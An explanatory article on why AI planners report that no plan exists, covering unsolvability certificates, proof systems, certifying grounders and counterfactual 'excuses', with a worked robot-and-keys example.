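# Explaining why an AI planner has no solution

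## Planning tasks and what it means that no plan exists

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with finding sequences of actions that reach a goal. A planner is a program that takes a description of a situation, the available actions and the goal, and searches for such a sequence. Because it works from the description alone, the same planner can route parcels, organise an office workflow or direct a robot around a house.

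Sometimes a planner reports that no sequence of actions reaches the goal, and the person who set the goal will usually want to know why. Research on explanation in planning has mostly dealt with justifying plans that the planner did find. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) still describes explaining unsolvability as largely open and understudied, and most of the existing work covers only classical planning, the simplest kind. In classical planning, the starting situation is fully known, each action always has the same effect, and actions happen one at a time.

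### Tasks and plans

A classical planning task has four parts, which Pozanco, Totis and colleagues (2026), in *Planning Task Shielding*, write as a tuple ⟨F, A, I, G⟩. F is a set of fluents, facts about the world that actions can depend on or change, such as where a key is or whether a door is locked. A state is the set of fluents that are true at a given moment; any fluent outside the set is false. I is the starting state, and G, the goal, is a set of fluents that must be true at the end. A is the set of actions. Each action *a* has preconditions PRE(*a*), the fluents that must be true before the action can happen, and two kinds of effect: ADD(*a*), the fluents it makes true, and DEL(*a*), the fluents it makes false. If PRE(*a*) ⊆ *s*, then carrying out *a* in state *s* produces the new state

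γ(*s*, *a*) = (*s* \ DEL(*a*)) ∪ ADD(*a*).

A plan is a sequence of actions that starts in I, in which each action's preconditions hold when its turn comes, and which ends in a state that contains G. The task is unsolvable if no such sequence exists, of any length. (The empty sequence counts. If the goal already holds at the start, doing nothing is a plan.)

*Coming Up with Good Excuses* (Göbelbecker, Keller and colleagues, 2010) gives an example small enough to check by hand, in a domain called Keys. A robot is in room 0, and its goal is to be in room 1. Door 1 leads from room 0 to room 1, door 2 leads from room 0 to room 2, and both doors are locked. The key to door 1 is in room 2, and the key to door 2 is in room 1.

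The robot can go through an unlocked door, unlock a door if it holds the right key, and pick up a key in the room where it stands. That gives six actions worth trying at the start:

| Action | Precondition | Starting state |
|---|---|---|
| Go through door 1 to room 1 | Door 1 is unlocked | Door 1 is locked |
| Go through door 2 to room 2 | Door 2 is unlocked | Door 2 is locked |
| Unlock door 1 | The robot holds key 1 | Key 1 is in room 2 |
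| Unlock door 2 | The robot holds key 2 | Key 2 is in room 1 |
| Pick up key 1 | The robot is in room 2 | The robot is in room 0 |
| Pick up key 2 | The robot is in room 1 | The robot is in room 0 |

Every possible first action fails, so the robot cannot begin any sequence of actions. We can describe 192 arrangements of this world (three places for the robot, four for each key, counting the robot's hand, and two conditions for each door), but the robot can reach only the one it starts in.

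If door 2 had been unlocked at the start, a five-step plan would exist: go to room 2, pick up key 1, go back to room 0, unlock door 1, and go to room 1.

### Three situations behind "no plan"

When a planner comes back without a plan, one of three things may have happened, and they call for different answers.

The task may really have no plan. The Keys task is one example. *OntoPlan* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026) provides another in a set of household instructions written to test robot planning systems. One instruction is to bring a book from the living room to a bedroom on another floor without using the stairs, because the baby is on them. The only route uses the stairs. In such a case the reason lies in the task, and an explanation has to identify it in a form the person can act on. They might then fetch a key, give up on the book or move the baby.

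The planner may also have run out of time or memory. Then nobody knows yet whether a plan exists, and any reason given for its absence would be made up. The right response is to say so and allow more time, or try another planner. This happens often. Bäckström, Jonsson and Ståhlberg (2013), in *Fast Detection of Unsolvable Planning Instances Using Local Consistency*, gave six unsolvable tasks to several standard planners, with a limit of 30 minutes and 4 gigabytes of memory. The planners recognised only one of the six as unsolvable, a close relative of the Keys task in which each of two locked rooms held a key to the other, and one planner missed even that.

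One of the tasks the planners missed shows that the difficulty of the search may have little to do with why a task is unsolvable. A truck that can carry one package at a time must take two packages down a one-way road, which is impossible because it can't go back for the second. The same task also contains a separate network of eight towns, where another truck can deliver all eight of its packages. The planners got stuck searching through the different ways to arrange those deliveries. Bäckström and colleagues built a method to detect unsolvable tasks by checking small groups of variables in isolation. If any group has no plan, neither does the whole task. The method identified the truck task as unsolvable in about a tenth of a second, and it recognised all six tasks as unsolvable. However, it is incomplete, because for any fixed group size it will miss some unsolvable tasks.

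Bäckström and colleagues put part of the blame on the planning competitions of the time, which used only solvable tasks and so rewarded planners for finding solutions quickly. This prepared planners poorly for uses where the hoped-for result is that no plan exists. In penetration testing, the goal represents a successful break-in, and the system counts as safe if no plan reaches it. Pozanco and colleagues give a milder office example, in which the goal is an application that someone has both approved and escalated, a state that should never arise. A tester who treated a timeout as proof that no plan exists would be declaring the system safe before the check was finished.

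Finally, the description of the world may be wrong, in which case the user needs a correction to it. Göbelbecker and colleagues came to the subject through this problem while working on a household robot whose sensors often malfunctioned. If the vision system failed to detect an object on a table, for example, the planner could not find a plan for a goal that depended on that object.

Language models that write planning tasks make it easy to produce many such errors. Nam and colleagues examined DELTA, a system in which a language model turns an instruction and a text description of a house into a formal task for an ordinary planner. DELTA returned no plan for 84 of 150 household instructions. In 61 of these cases, the generated task used objects that it had never declared, mostly rooms, doors or stairs. In 18, it left out facts about the starting state that a plan depended on. The remaining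 five had other formal errors, and the planner's time limit caused none of the 84 failures. Nam and colleagues' own system, with the same planner and houses, returned executable plans for 149 of the 150 instructions, so the instructions themselves were not the problem. The 18 tasks with missing facts are the most troublesome kind for an explainer, because they were well formed and really had no plan, but didn't describe the house correctly.

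A planner cannot distinguish an impossible request from a misdescribed one, because it has only the description to work from. Suppose a spare key to door 1 lies on the floor of room 0, but the robot's camera has missed it. The planner will still find that no plan exists. A proof of this will be correct given the description, but the owner, who can see the key, will find it useless. Often a person is needed to notice the mismatch, and whether they do may depend on what the explanation shows them.

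### How hard the question is

Better engineering can reduce timeouts but is unlikely to eliminate them. Bylander (1994) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete for propositional planning, the kind defined above. The STRIPS notation is named after an early planning system from the Stanford Research Institute. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input, however long it takes. A problem is PSPACE-complete if it is in PSPACE and every other problem in PSPACE can be efficiently translated into it. A fast method for deciding whether a plan exists would therefore give a fast method for every problem in PSPACE.

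The memory bound is not obvious, because a task with *n* fluents has up to 2ⁿ states and its shortest plan may pass through a large share of them. A divide-and-conquer search stays within the bound. To find out whether the robot can get from state *s* to state *t* in at most 2ᵏ steps, the search tries each possible halfway state *m* and checks whether the robot can get from *s* to *m*, and then from *m* to *t*, in at most 2ᵏ⁻¹ steps each. The two checks run one after the other, so they can use the same memory. The halving goes only about *n* levels deep, and each level needs to store only a few states of *n* bits. The search therefore needs little memory, but it takes an astronomical amount of time.

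*Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁* (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Bylander's result holds even when actions are restricted to at most two preconditions and two effects. The paper studies actions with a single precondition and a single effect, for which the exact complexity is still open. Even with only six fluents, the shortest plan can take 39 actions, and confirming that no task of that size needs more took about two weeks on one processor core.

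Planners do well on many large tasks whose structure suits them but get stuck on some small ones. Every known method that always gives the right answer takes exponential time on some tasks. A task with thirty fluents can have more than a billion states. A user who asks whether a task is impossible may therefore have to accept that nobody knows.

### Why an absence is hard to explain

The complexity result is the same for both answers, since a procedure that decides whether a plan exists also decides whether none does. When the answer is yes, the planner returns a plan, which is enough to prove the answer because anyone can check its steps. A no is a claim about every possible sequence of actions, and it comes with no plan to check.

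This problem is hard to see in the Keys task because the search ends at the initial state. If we add twenty lamps to room 0 and let the robot switch each one on and off, it can reach 1,048,576 states. It still can't get into room 1, for the same reason as before, but a full record of the search would consist of over a million entries about lamps.

*Explainable Planning* (Fox, Long and Magazzeni, 2017) lists "Why can't you do that?" among the questions a planner should be able to answer. Techniques from model checking, a family of methods for verifying that a system never enters a bad state, can establish that no plan exists, but Fox and colleagues point out that this does not yet explain why. They consider it extremely challenging to turn an exhaustive search into a short, clear argument.

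The usual ways of explaining a plan are of little help when no plan exists. They normally tie each action to the subgoal it serves, for example by saying that the robot picked up a key to open a door later. Sreedharan, Srivastava and colleagues (2019) observe in *Why Couldn't You do that?* that an unsolvable task has no valid plans to extract subgoals from, and suggest that such situations can be the hardest to understand or debug.

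### What the user is asking

A "why" question usually implies a comparison. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2021) calls a question contrastive if it has the form "why A rather than B?", where B, the foil, is the alternative the questioner expected. People often leave the foil unsaid, so an answer may address the wrong one. When the bank robber Willie Sutton was asked why he robbed banks, he replied, "That's where the money is." This explained why he robbed banks rather than other things, but the questioner presumably wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than not robbing them.

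When a planner has produced a plan, Krarup and colleagues add the user's foil to the task as a constraint, compute a new plan and let the user compare it with the original. When the task is unsolvable, neither plan exists. The user is then asking "why no plan, rather than some plan?", and the foil is the expectation that something would have worked.

That expectation can be specific. Someone who believes that door 2 is unlocked expects the five-step plan from earlier to work and needs to be told that the door is locked. Someone else may know every fact in the task but not have noticed that each key is behind the door that the other key opens. Sreedharan and colleagues also distinguish users who lack some knowledge of the task from users who have not worked through its consequences. In their example, a woman orders a taxi for herself and three friends and learns that the service can only send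 two cars. She does not know about a new city regulation on how many passengers a taxi may carry, and she could not have worked it out by reasoning.

Researchers have proposed four main kinds of answer to such a person. A certificate is a proof of unsolvability that an independent program can check, so nobody has to trust the planner. An excuse is a small change to the starting state that would make the task solvable. For example, if key 1 had been in room 0, the robot could have let itself in. An explanation by goal conflict names goals that no plan can achieve together. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) uses this kind of explanation to answer a user who asks why a task is unsolvable. An explanation by landmark names a subgoal that every plan would have to achieve and that the robot cannot reach, such as holding key 1. An abstraction, which is a simpler version of the task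 that leaves some fluents out, may help to find that subgoal.

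## The view that a user needs a proof that can be checked

When a planner reports that the robot cannot get into room 1, the owner may first want to know whether the report is true. Planners are large programs with many search strategies and optimisations, and such programs have bugs. Some researchers therefore think that a report of "no plan" should come with a proof that a separate, much simpler program can check.

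Eriksson, Röger and Helmert argue for this view in *Unsolvability Certificates for Classical Planning* (2017). A planner's answer can be wrong because of a software bug, a hardware fault or deliberate tampering. If the answer is a plan, validation programs such as VAL can check its steps, but no such tool existed for the answer that no plan exists. Users had "no choice but to trust the planner blindly" (Eriksson, Röger and Helmert, *Inductive Certificates of Unsolvability for Domain-Independent Planning*, 2018).

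In the first planning competition for unsolvable tasks, in 2016, a planner could guess "unsolvable" whenever its search found no plan. To deter this, the organisers disqualified a planner from a whole domain if it gave that answer for a solvable task. The rule works for organisers because they already know which tasks have plans. Someone with a new task doesn't know this, so they can't tell whether the planner searched properly or guessed.

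Eriksson and colleagues want a proof format in which every unsolvable task has a proof, planners can produce that proof without much extra work, and a checker can verify it quickly. They also want many kinds of planner to be able to use the same format.

### A set of states with no way out

Their certificate is a set of states S that meets three conditions:

1. S contains the starting state.
2. S contains no goal state.
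3. No action leads from a state in S to a state outside S.

If such a set exists, the task has no plan of any length. Any sequence of actions starts in S, by the first condition, and each action leads to a state in S, by the third. The sequence therefore never reaches a goal state, because S contains none. A checker that has confirmed the three conditions does not need any information about how the planner searched.

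For any unsolvable task, the set of all states reachable from the starting state is a certificate of this kind. It contains the starting state, and no action leads out of it. No goal state is in the set, because otherwise the task would have a plan.

In the Keys task, the starting state alone is enough. It isn't a goal state, because the robot is in room 0, and no action leads out of it, because none of the six actions is possible. If an open door joined room 0 to an empty side room, the starting state would no longer be enough, because the robot could leave it by going into the side room. A set of two states would be enough, one with the robot in room 0 and the other with it in the side room, with everything else the same in both. The robot could only go back and forth between the two rooms.

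A task usually has many certificates. In the original Keys task, the smallest contains one state and the largest contains the 32 states, out of 192, from which the robot can never get into room 1. A planner that searches forwards from the start will naturally produce the smallest certificate, while one that searches backwards from the goal will produce the largest, which contains every state its search failed to reach.

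### Describing a huge set with a short formula

Listing the states soon becomes impractical. In the Keys task with twenty lamps, a certificate has to cover over a million states. Eriksson and colleagues therefore describe the set with a logical formula about the task's fluents. A state belongs to the set if it makes the formula true.

In the Keys task with lamps, ten fluents can never become true:

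- the robot is in room 1, or in room 2;
- the robot holds key 1, or key 2;
- door 1 is unlocked, or door 2 is;
- key 1 is in room 0, or in room 1;
- key 2 is in room 0, or in room 2.

If we number these fluents v₁ to v₁₀, the certificate is the formula that makes them all false:

φ = ¬v₁ ∧ ¬v₂ ∧ … ∧ ¬v₁₀.

Because φ does not mention the lamps, it covers every combination of lamp states, and adding a twenty-first lamp would not make it longer. It also covers some meaningless states, such as those in which the robot is in no room. These do not invalidate the certificate, which may contain states that the robot never reaches.

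The checker tests the three conditions on the formula itself. First it evaluates φ in the starting state, where all ten fluents are indeed false. Then it tests whether φ rules out the goal, which it does, because the goal requires the robot to be in room 1. For the third condition, the checker takes each action *a* in turn and gives every fluent *v* a second copy, *v*′, for its value after the action. A formula τₐ describes what the action does. The preconditions are true before it, the fluents that it adds are true afterwards, the fluents that it deletes are false afterwards, and every other fluent keeps its value (*v* ↔ *v*′). The checker must confirm that

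φ ∧ τₐ ⊨ φ′,

where φ′ is the same formula about the second copies, and ⊨ means that the right side is true whenever the left side is. Switching a lamp on or off affects none of the ten fluents, so they stay false and φ′ follows. Every other action needs at least one of the ten to be true beforehand, so φ and τₐ contradict each other and the test passes automatically. The checker runs one such test per action and never has to go through the million states.

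These tests can be very hard for arbitrary formulas. Eriksson and colleagues therefore limit certificates to kinds of formula that make the tests fast. One kind is the binary decision diagram, which resembles a flowchart that branches on one fluent at a time. The others are two restricted types of clause formula, and φ belongs to both. Checking time then grows only polynomially with the size of the task and the certificate.

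Wang and Abdulaziz (2025), in *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems*, note that proofs of unsolvability can be exponentially long in the worst case unless NP equals PSPACE. NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a computer can check quickly. If any proof format provided such a proof for every unsolvable task, NP would equal PSPACE, which most researchers think is false.

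### How planners find and combine dead ends

Many planners already prove during search that particular states cannot lead to the goal, and the 2016 competition encouraged several new ways of doing so. A common approach is to simplify the task in a way that can only make it easier. If the easier version has no plan, neither does the real one. The delete relaxation, for example, ignores the fact that actions can make fluents false, so a robot that moves into a new room still counts as being in the old one. The ten fluents above are exactly those that remain out of reach under this relaxation, and a planner can find them in time proportional to the size of the task description. Merge-and-shrink methods treat many states as one. Other methods work out which pairs of fluents can never be true together. The Trapper algorithm looks directly for sets of states that no action can leave. In Steinmetz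 and Hoffmann's clause-learning search, the planner refines its test for dead ends as it searches, so it recognises more of them later.

Eriksson and colleagues changed Fast Downward, a widely used planner, to write certificates, and ran it on 702 unsolvable tasks. With merge-and-shrink, the planner proved 223 tasks unsolvable without writing certificates and 191 when writing them, and the checker confirmed 155 of those certificates. With the delete relaxation, the corresponding numbers were 212, 136 and 123. The checker had four hours per task, and it failed to confirm a certificate only when it ran out of time or memory.

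These certificates had a more basic limitation. A planner often uses several methods at once, and a single formula could not combine them when, for example, one needed decision diagrams and another needed clauses. Eriksson, Röger and Helmert (2018) solved this in *A Proof System for Unsolvable Planning Tasks* by building the proof from smaller statements, mostly about dead states. A state is dead if no plan passes through it, either because it can't be reached from the start or because the goal can't be reached from it.

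The system has eleven rules for deriving new statements from old ones. Some are simple, such as the rule that the union of two dead sets is dead. The most important one extends the earlier certificates. It applies to a set S from which every action leads either back into S or into a set already known to be dead. If S contains no goal states, or only dead ones, S is dead too. Proving that the starting state is dead proves that the task is unsolvable. Similar rules work backwards from the goal.

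Suppose room 0 in the Keys task also has a chute down to a cellar with no way out. One part of the proof shows that all states with the robot in the cellar are dead, because none is a goal state and no action gets the robot out. At the start, the robot can only go down the chute, so the starting state is dead as well. One method could supply the part about the cellar and another the rest, each with its own kind of formula.

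Eriksson and colleagues tested the system on 697 unsolvable tasks, with a limit of 30 minutes for the planner and four hours for the checker. The table gives how many tasks a planner proved unsolvable with each method.

| Method | Without writing proofs | With proofs | Proofs the checker confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete relaxation | 211 | 168 | 167 |
| Merge-and-shrink | 230 | 191 | 184 |
| Pairs of fluents | 183 | 177 | 177 |
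| Merge-and-shrink with pairs | 204 | 199 | 195 |
| Clause learning | 385 | 386 | 383 |

For most of these methods, then, producing proofs adds little overhead. (The extra task for clause learning is probably due to variation in running times.) The new proofs can also be much smaller than the older certificates. In one extreme case, the proof took up 60 kilobytes and the certificate 19.2 gigabytes.

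The checker also revealed that the clause-learning planner differed from its published description. It at first rejected the planner's proofs in two domains because the program used a stronger test for dead ends, which relied on extra information about which fluents exclude each other. The proofs passed once they included this information. The difference was harmless, but a user who saw only the planner's answer could not have told it apart from a serious bug.

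### The links that a certificate leaves open

A certificate covers the reasoning from a formal task to the verdict, so the user still relies on the program that produced the formal task and on the checker. Three later projects extend proofs to other kinds of planning and to other parts of this process.

*Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (Dold, Helmert and colleagues, 2025) deals with planners that guarantee the cheapest plan. This guarantee includes the claim that no plan costs less than some bound B. The proofs consist of pseudo-Boolean constraints, which are inequalities over variables that are each 0 or 1, such as 2*x* + *y* + *z* ≥ 2. Unlike plain logic, these make it easy to reason about sums of costs. The certificate describes a set of pairs, each consisting of a state and the cost of reaching it. The set must contain the starting state at cost 0 and no goal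 state at a cost below B. Whenever it contains a pair, it must also contain every pair that one more action leads to within the bound.

For example, if door 2 is unlocked at the start of the Keys task, the robot has a five-step plan. A certificate with B = 5 would show that it cannot get into room 1 in fewer than five steps. The same method can prove that no plan exists at all. A task with *n* fluents has at most 2ⁿ states, and a plan never needs to visit the same state twice. So if every action costs 1 and no plan costs less than 2ⁿ, there is no plan.

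With such a proof, the user does not have to trust the planner's search or the estimates that guide it. The user still has to trust the program that validates the plan and its cost, and the one that confirms that the constraints describe the task correctly. A general-purpose checker called VeriPB can verify the proof, and VeriPB is itself formally verified, meaning that it has been mathematically proved to work correctly. Dold and colleagues ran no experiments, so they did not measure the overhead of writing the proof. They analysed it for A*, the standard search algorithm for optimal planning. If A* takes its estimates from a pattern database, a table of costs worked out in advance for a simplified version of the task, writing the proof multiplies the running time by at most a constant factor, whose size is unknown. If the estimates are based on the delete relaxation, part of the proof can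 take work proportional to the number of fluents for each action, so the overhead may grow with the task.

In work first released in October 2025, Wang and Abdulaziz studied temporal planning, in which actions take time and can overlap. One of their examples is a dark cellar with three broken fuses and one match. The match burns for five seconds, each fuse takes two seconds to mend, and the person has only one free hand, so the match goes out before all three can be mended.

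Wang and Abdulaziz use an existing program instead of building a new planner that writes proofs. They translate the task into a network of timed automata, which are simple machines with states and clocks, and the program can certify that the network never reaches its goal. An error in the translation could make the certificate wrong about the original task, and the translation is hard to check by eye. Even for the three fuses, it takes 27 clock constraints just to stop mending actions from interfering at the same instant. Wang and Abdulaziz therefore proved the translation correct in Isabelle/HOL, a system that checks mathematical proofs down to the axioms of logic. Their main theorem is that if the task has a valid plan, the network can reach its goal, so if the network can't reach its goal, the task has no plan.

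The translation checks some numeric conditions only at the start and end of an action, so the network may reach its goal even when the real task has no plan. The system may then fail to prove the task unsolvable, but it won't call a solvable task unsolvable.

The definitions, program and proofs total about 43,000 lines. Language models wrote nearly all of the 15,800 lines that handle numeric quantities such as battery charge. This matters less than it would in ordinary software, because Isabelle checks every proof regardless of who wrote it. People still need to read the definitions and the main theorem to check that they match the intended meaning of "no plan".

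The user does not need to trust the program that searches the network, because a verified checker checks its certificate. The user still has to trust Isabelle's core, the compiler, the hardware, the program that reads the task file, and the grounder, which prepares the task for translation. In tests on 397 unsolvable tasks, the system proved 75 unsolvable within 30 minutes each. Five unverified alternatives proved between 2 and 146, and three of them proved more than the verified system. This gives only a rough idea of how much certification reduces performance, because the systems also search in different ways.

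The grounder matters because people usually write planning tasks with general rules. The Keys task might have one rule saying that the robot can go through any unlocked door, which the grounder would turn into a separate action for each door. If a bug made the grounder leave out a door, a solvable task could become unsolvable, and the certificate would still pass every check. Van Caudenberg, Cantero and colleagues (2026) call this a trust gap in *Towards a Certifying Grounder*. Their grounder records each step as it turns the general rules into particular ones. A checker then replays the steps and confirms that they lead to the grounder's output.

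Writing down the steps added very little time, and checking took no more than two or three times as long as grounding in most cases. Memory was a bigger problem, as the checker ran out of memory on 66 of the 505 tasks that the grounder completed and out of time on 3. Van Caudenberg and colleagues kept the checker simple so that someone could formally verify it, but this has not been done yet. Their grounder works on problems in first-order logic, not on planning languages, so the gap in planning remains.

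### Proof without understanding

Sreedharan, Srivastava and colleagues object that certificates are designed for automatic verification and do little to help people understand. The Keys task partly supports this. The ten-fluent certificate is short enough to read, and it correctly lists what the robot can never bring about. But the owner would still have to work out that each key is behind the door the other key opens, and the list doesn't show which fact to change. A decision diagram with thousands of nodes would be much harder to understand.

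Eriksson and colleagues concede that their 2017 certificates are hard to understand and reason about, even for a programmer trying to find out why one is invalid. The 2018 proofs are easier to debug because the checker can identify the exact step that fails. This helps the person who maintains the planner more than the user whose task has no solution.

In many of the tasks Wang and Abdulaziz used in their tests, battery-powered robots have to carry pallets from a depot to places where the pallets are treated. OPTIC, one of the unverified planners, recognised 101 of these tasks as unsolvable because no robot had enough charge to move. A warehouse manager could understand that reason and act on it. But a certificate based on exploring the possible states could prove the tasks unsolvable without anyone noticing that the batteries were the problem.

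One can reply that people often have good reason to rely on something they don't understand. Van Caudenberg and colleagues mention matching kidney donors with recipients as one use of solvers. If a solver finds no possible match for a patient, the hospital needs to know whether this is correct. An independent check gives the hospital good reason to accept the answer, even if no one on the staff could follow the proof. The same is true for a security tester who wants to know that no sequence of actions leads to a break-in. If the answer were wrong, an explanation that is easy to follow would do more harm than good.

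This reply is convincing on the question of what to believe, though whether a checked proof is enough for trusting an autonomous agent is a larger question. But a proof does not help a user decide what to do next. An owner who is certain that the robot can't get into room 1 still doesn't know how to get it in, and the hospital may also need to know whether a different donor would make a match possible. For these purposes a proof is useful mainly as a first step, because it ensures that any further explanation is of something true. It may also provide material for that explanation. Van Caudenberg and colleagues cite work from 2026 that uses proof-writing solvers to generate step-by-step explanations.

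### Correct proofs about wrong descriptions

Even a perfect chain of checks starts from a description of the world and never compares it with the world itself. When the robot's camera missed the spare key, the certificate still passed every check. Reading the certificate wouldn't reveal the missing key either, because a key that isn't in the description can't appear in the proof. The 18 household tasks from which DELTA left out facts also all have valid certificates.

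Mistakes in a description can also make an impossible task look possible. Van Caudenberg and colleagues give the example of two pigeons that each need their own hole when there is only one. If the input lists one of the pigeons as a hole, the problem has a solution, because no rule prevents a pigeon from being a hole. A certifying grounder would translate this mistake faithfully.

A mistake of this second kind tends to show up when someone acts on the plan. If the description wrongly lists door 2 as unlocked, the robot will head for room 2 and find the door locked. But after a report of "no plan", the robot stays where it is, so nothing happens that would show the description was wrong. A certificate could make the mistake last longer if the owner confuses a proof about the description with a proof about the house and stops looking for the spare key.

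## The view that an explanation says what would have to change

When the robot's camera has missed the spare key, the answer "the robot could get into room 1 if there were a key to door 1 in room 0" would be more useful than a certificate. The owner can see the key, so they would know at once what had gone wrong. If there were no spare key, they would know from the same answer what to fetch.

Göbelbecker and colleagues call this kind of explanation an "excuse" and treat it as a counterfactual, a statement about what would follow if something were different. Their household robot, from the DESIRE project, could easily detect that it had no plan, but they also wanted it to tell its user what had gone wrong. Nobody could foresee every fault in a real home, so they looked for a method that would work on any planning task.

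An excuse lists facts that someone can check if they doubt the description of the world, or try to change if they trust it. For example, if a robot in the living room can't tidy the kitchen table because the kitchen door is locked, the excuse identifies the door, and the robot can ask a person to open it.

### Which changes count as an excuse

One could make an unsolvable task solvable by changing its goal, its actions or its starting state. Göbelbecker and colleagues leave the goal alone because ignoring what the user asked for would not normally pass as an excuse. They leave the actions alone because there are far more ways to change them than to change the starting state. An excuse therefore changes only the starting state, though it may also add objects, such as a new key.

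This still allows the useless answer that the robot could have started in room 1. Göbelbecker and colleagues rule it out by forbidding changes to any fluent that contributes to the goal. A fluent contributes to the goal if changing it alone would turn some non-goal state into a goal state. In the Keys task, only the robot's position does this. Unlocking door 1 is allowed, although it leaves the robot one step from the goal.

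They also give each key one position with several possible values, instead of a separate true-or-false fluent for each place. With separate fluents, a single change could put key 1 in room 0 while leaving it in room 2.

Many excuses remain, and Göbelbecker and colleagues grade them as acceptable, good or perfect. Let D(χ) be the set of changes that an excuse χ makes. The excuse is acceptable if no excuse χ′ makes only some of those changes (D(χ′) ⊂ D(χ)). Moving both keys to room 0 would let the robot into room 1, but it isn't an acceptable excuse, because moving either key alone would be enough.

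An acceptable excuse can still be shallow. If the robot's excuse is that door 1 was locked, the owner may ask why the robot didn't unlock it. It could have done so if key 1 had been in room 0, or if door 2 had been unlocked, since it could then have fetched the key. Either change explains the original excuse. The test for whether an excuse χ′ explains χ in this way starts with a plan that works under χ. The facts that this plan needs at its start become the goal of a new task, which keeps the original starting state. If χ′ is an acceptable excuse for the new task, it is at least as good as χ. It is better than χ if χ is not also at least as good as χ′.

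Repeating this test often leads to static facts, which no action can change, such as which rooms a door connects. In the Keys task, it leads in a circle. If door 2 were unlocked, the robot could fetch key 1, enter room 1 and pick up key 2. If it held key 2, it could unlock door 2. Göbelbecker and colleagues compare this to the children's song "There's a Hole in the Bucket", in which mending the bucket requires the bucket. They find these circular excuses at least as intuitive as adding a new key or door, which would break the circle. They therefore call an excuse good if no other is better, or if it and some other excuse explain each other.

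This definition counts more excuses as good than they seem to intend. They describe unlocking door 1 as an unsatisfactory excuse. But if door 1 were unlocked, the robot could walk into room 1, pick up key 2, come back and unlock door 2. The two unlocked doors explain each other, so both are good excuses under the definition.

The last grade is the perfect excuse, which is a good excuse with the lowest cost. Each change has a cost, and the cost of an excuse is the sum of the costs of its changes. If moving a key costs less than changing a lock, for example, a perfect excuse for the Keys task will involve moving a key.

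### Letting a planner search for the excuse

Göbelbecker and colleagues find excuses by turning the search into another planning task, which they build in four steps:

1. Work backwards from the goal to find the fluents that matter for reaching it. Keep those whose needed values the robot could never bring about itself, and those that depend on each other in a circle. Under certain conditions, every good excuse consists only of such changes.
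2. Add an action for each remaining change, such as one that simply makes door 2 unlocked. Add a small stock of spare objects too, which stay out of play until an action brings them in.
3. Add a fluent called *started*, which every ordinary action makes true. The new actions require it to be false, so all of them have to come before the robot's first real step.
4. Price each change so high that it costs more than any ordinary plan could. Otherwise, the planner might prefer two changes and a short plan to one change and a long plan.

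A planner that guarantees a lowest-cost plan then solves the new task. The changes at the start of its plan form the excuse, and the rest of the plan is what the robot could do if those changes were made. The excuse is always acceptable, and it is perfect if it changes only static facts. Otherwise, the program takes the facts that the plan needed as its new goal and searches again. It stops when it finds nothing new. If the excuses form a cycle, it picks the one with the lowest cost in that cycle, so it can miss a good excuse with a lower cost elsewhere.

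We can trace this by hand for the Keys task, giving every change the same weight. The first excuse is that door 1 is unlocked, because the robot then needs only one step. The excuses from the next three searches are, in order, that the robot has key 1 in its hand, that door 2 is unlocked, and that the robot has key 2 in its hand. The search after that gives the door 1 excuse again. All four excuses have the same weight, so the owner could get any of them.

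Finding an excuse is no harder in principle than planning, as long as the number of new objects is limited. A program can try the possible changes one by one, reusing the same memory to check whether each makes the task solvable. For propositional planning, deciding whether an excuse exists is therefore PSPACE-complete, as is deciding whether a plan exists. If actions follow general rules and an excuse may add any number of objects, no program can decide in every case whether an excuse exists. The added objects could act as a computer's memory cells, so such a program could also decide whether any given computation ever stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible.

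Göbelbecker and colleagues tested their method on 17 solvable tasks from planning competitions, about deliveries, planetary rovers and warehouse storage. They damaged each task in four stages by deleting random facts or necessary objects, which gave 68 damaged tasks. They compared an optimal search, which guarantees the lowest-cost excuse, with a fast search that doesn't. With a limit of 30 minutes and 2 gigabytes of memory, the fast search found excuses for 60 of the damaged tasks and the optimal search for 29. In one delivery task, the fast search took about a second to find an excuse of cost 5.5, while the optimal search took 29 minutes to find one of cost 4.5.

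The fast search failed on every damaged version of the two largest storage tasks. A planner can normally treat the layout of a warehouse as fixed and simplify the task before searching. Once the task includes actions that change the layout, the planner has to allow for changes to every connection between two places. With these actions added, even the undamaged version of the largest task took 23 minutes.

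A second test used larger versions of the Keys task, with the rooms in a ring. Each locked door led to the next room, and the key to the first door was in the last room. Unlocking the first door, or giving the robot its key, was always enough to make the task solvable. The program had to trace the dependencies around the ring to find this.

| Rooms | Fast search | Cost of its excuse | Optimal search | Cost of its excuse |
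|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.9 seconds | 1 | 1 second | 1 |
| 6 | 2 seconds | 2 | 11 seconds | 1 |
| 9 | 14 seconds | 2 | 158 seconds | 1 |
| 12 | 73 seconds | 2 | 1,175 seconds | 1 |
| 16 | 822 seconds | 2 | No answer | – |

An owner with twelve rooms could wait about a minute for an excuse with twice the minimum cost, or twenty minutes for one with the minimum cost. In both tests, Göbelbecker and colleagues measured only time and cost. They did not report how often an excuse for a damaged task included the facts they had deleted, which someone debugging the task would most want to know.

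### Changing goals and actions as well

Gigante, Leofante and Micheli (2025), in *Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning*, allow changes to the goal and to the preconditions of actions as well as to the starting state. They also let the user ask for a particular kind of plan by describing it with a formula ψ in a temporal logic, which can express conditions such as "the truck eventually returns to the depot".

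A counterfactual scenario is a version of the task changed by as few edits as possible. In an existential scenario, at least one plan satisfies a condition ψ. In a universal scenario, there is at least one plan and every plan satisfies ψ. If ψ always holds, the existential scenario is the nearest task that has a plan.

The main example is a food delivery. A truck, some meat and some coffee beans are at a depot, and the driver is at a coffee shop. The driver has to take the meat to a butchery and the coffee to the coffee shop but cannot walk to the depot, so the task has no plan. In the existential scenario, the driver starts at the depot. The driver can then load both items, deliver the meat and drive on to the coffee shop.

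Suppose the user now wants a plan in which the truck visits the coffee shop before the butchery. No road leads from the coffee shop to the butchery, so the scenario loosens the precondition for driving to allow that trip. If the user wants the truck to end back at the depot in every plan, a universal scenario can add this to the goal.

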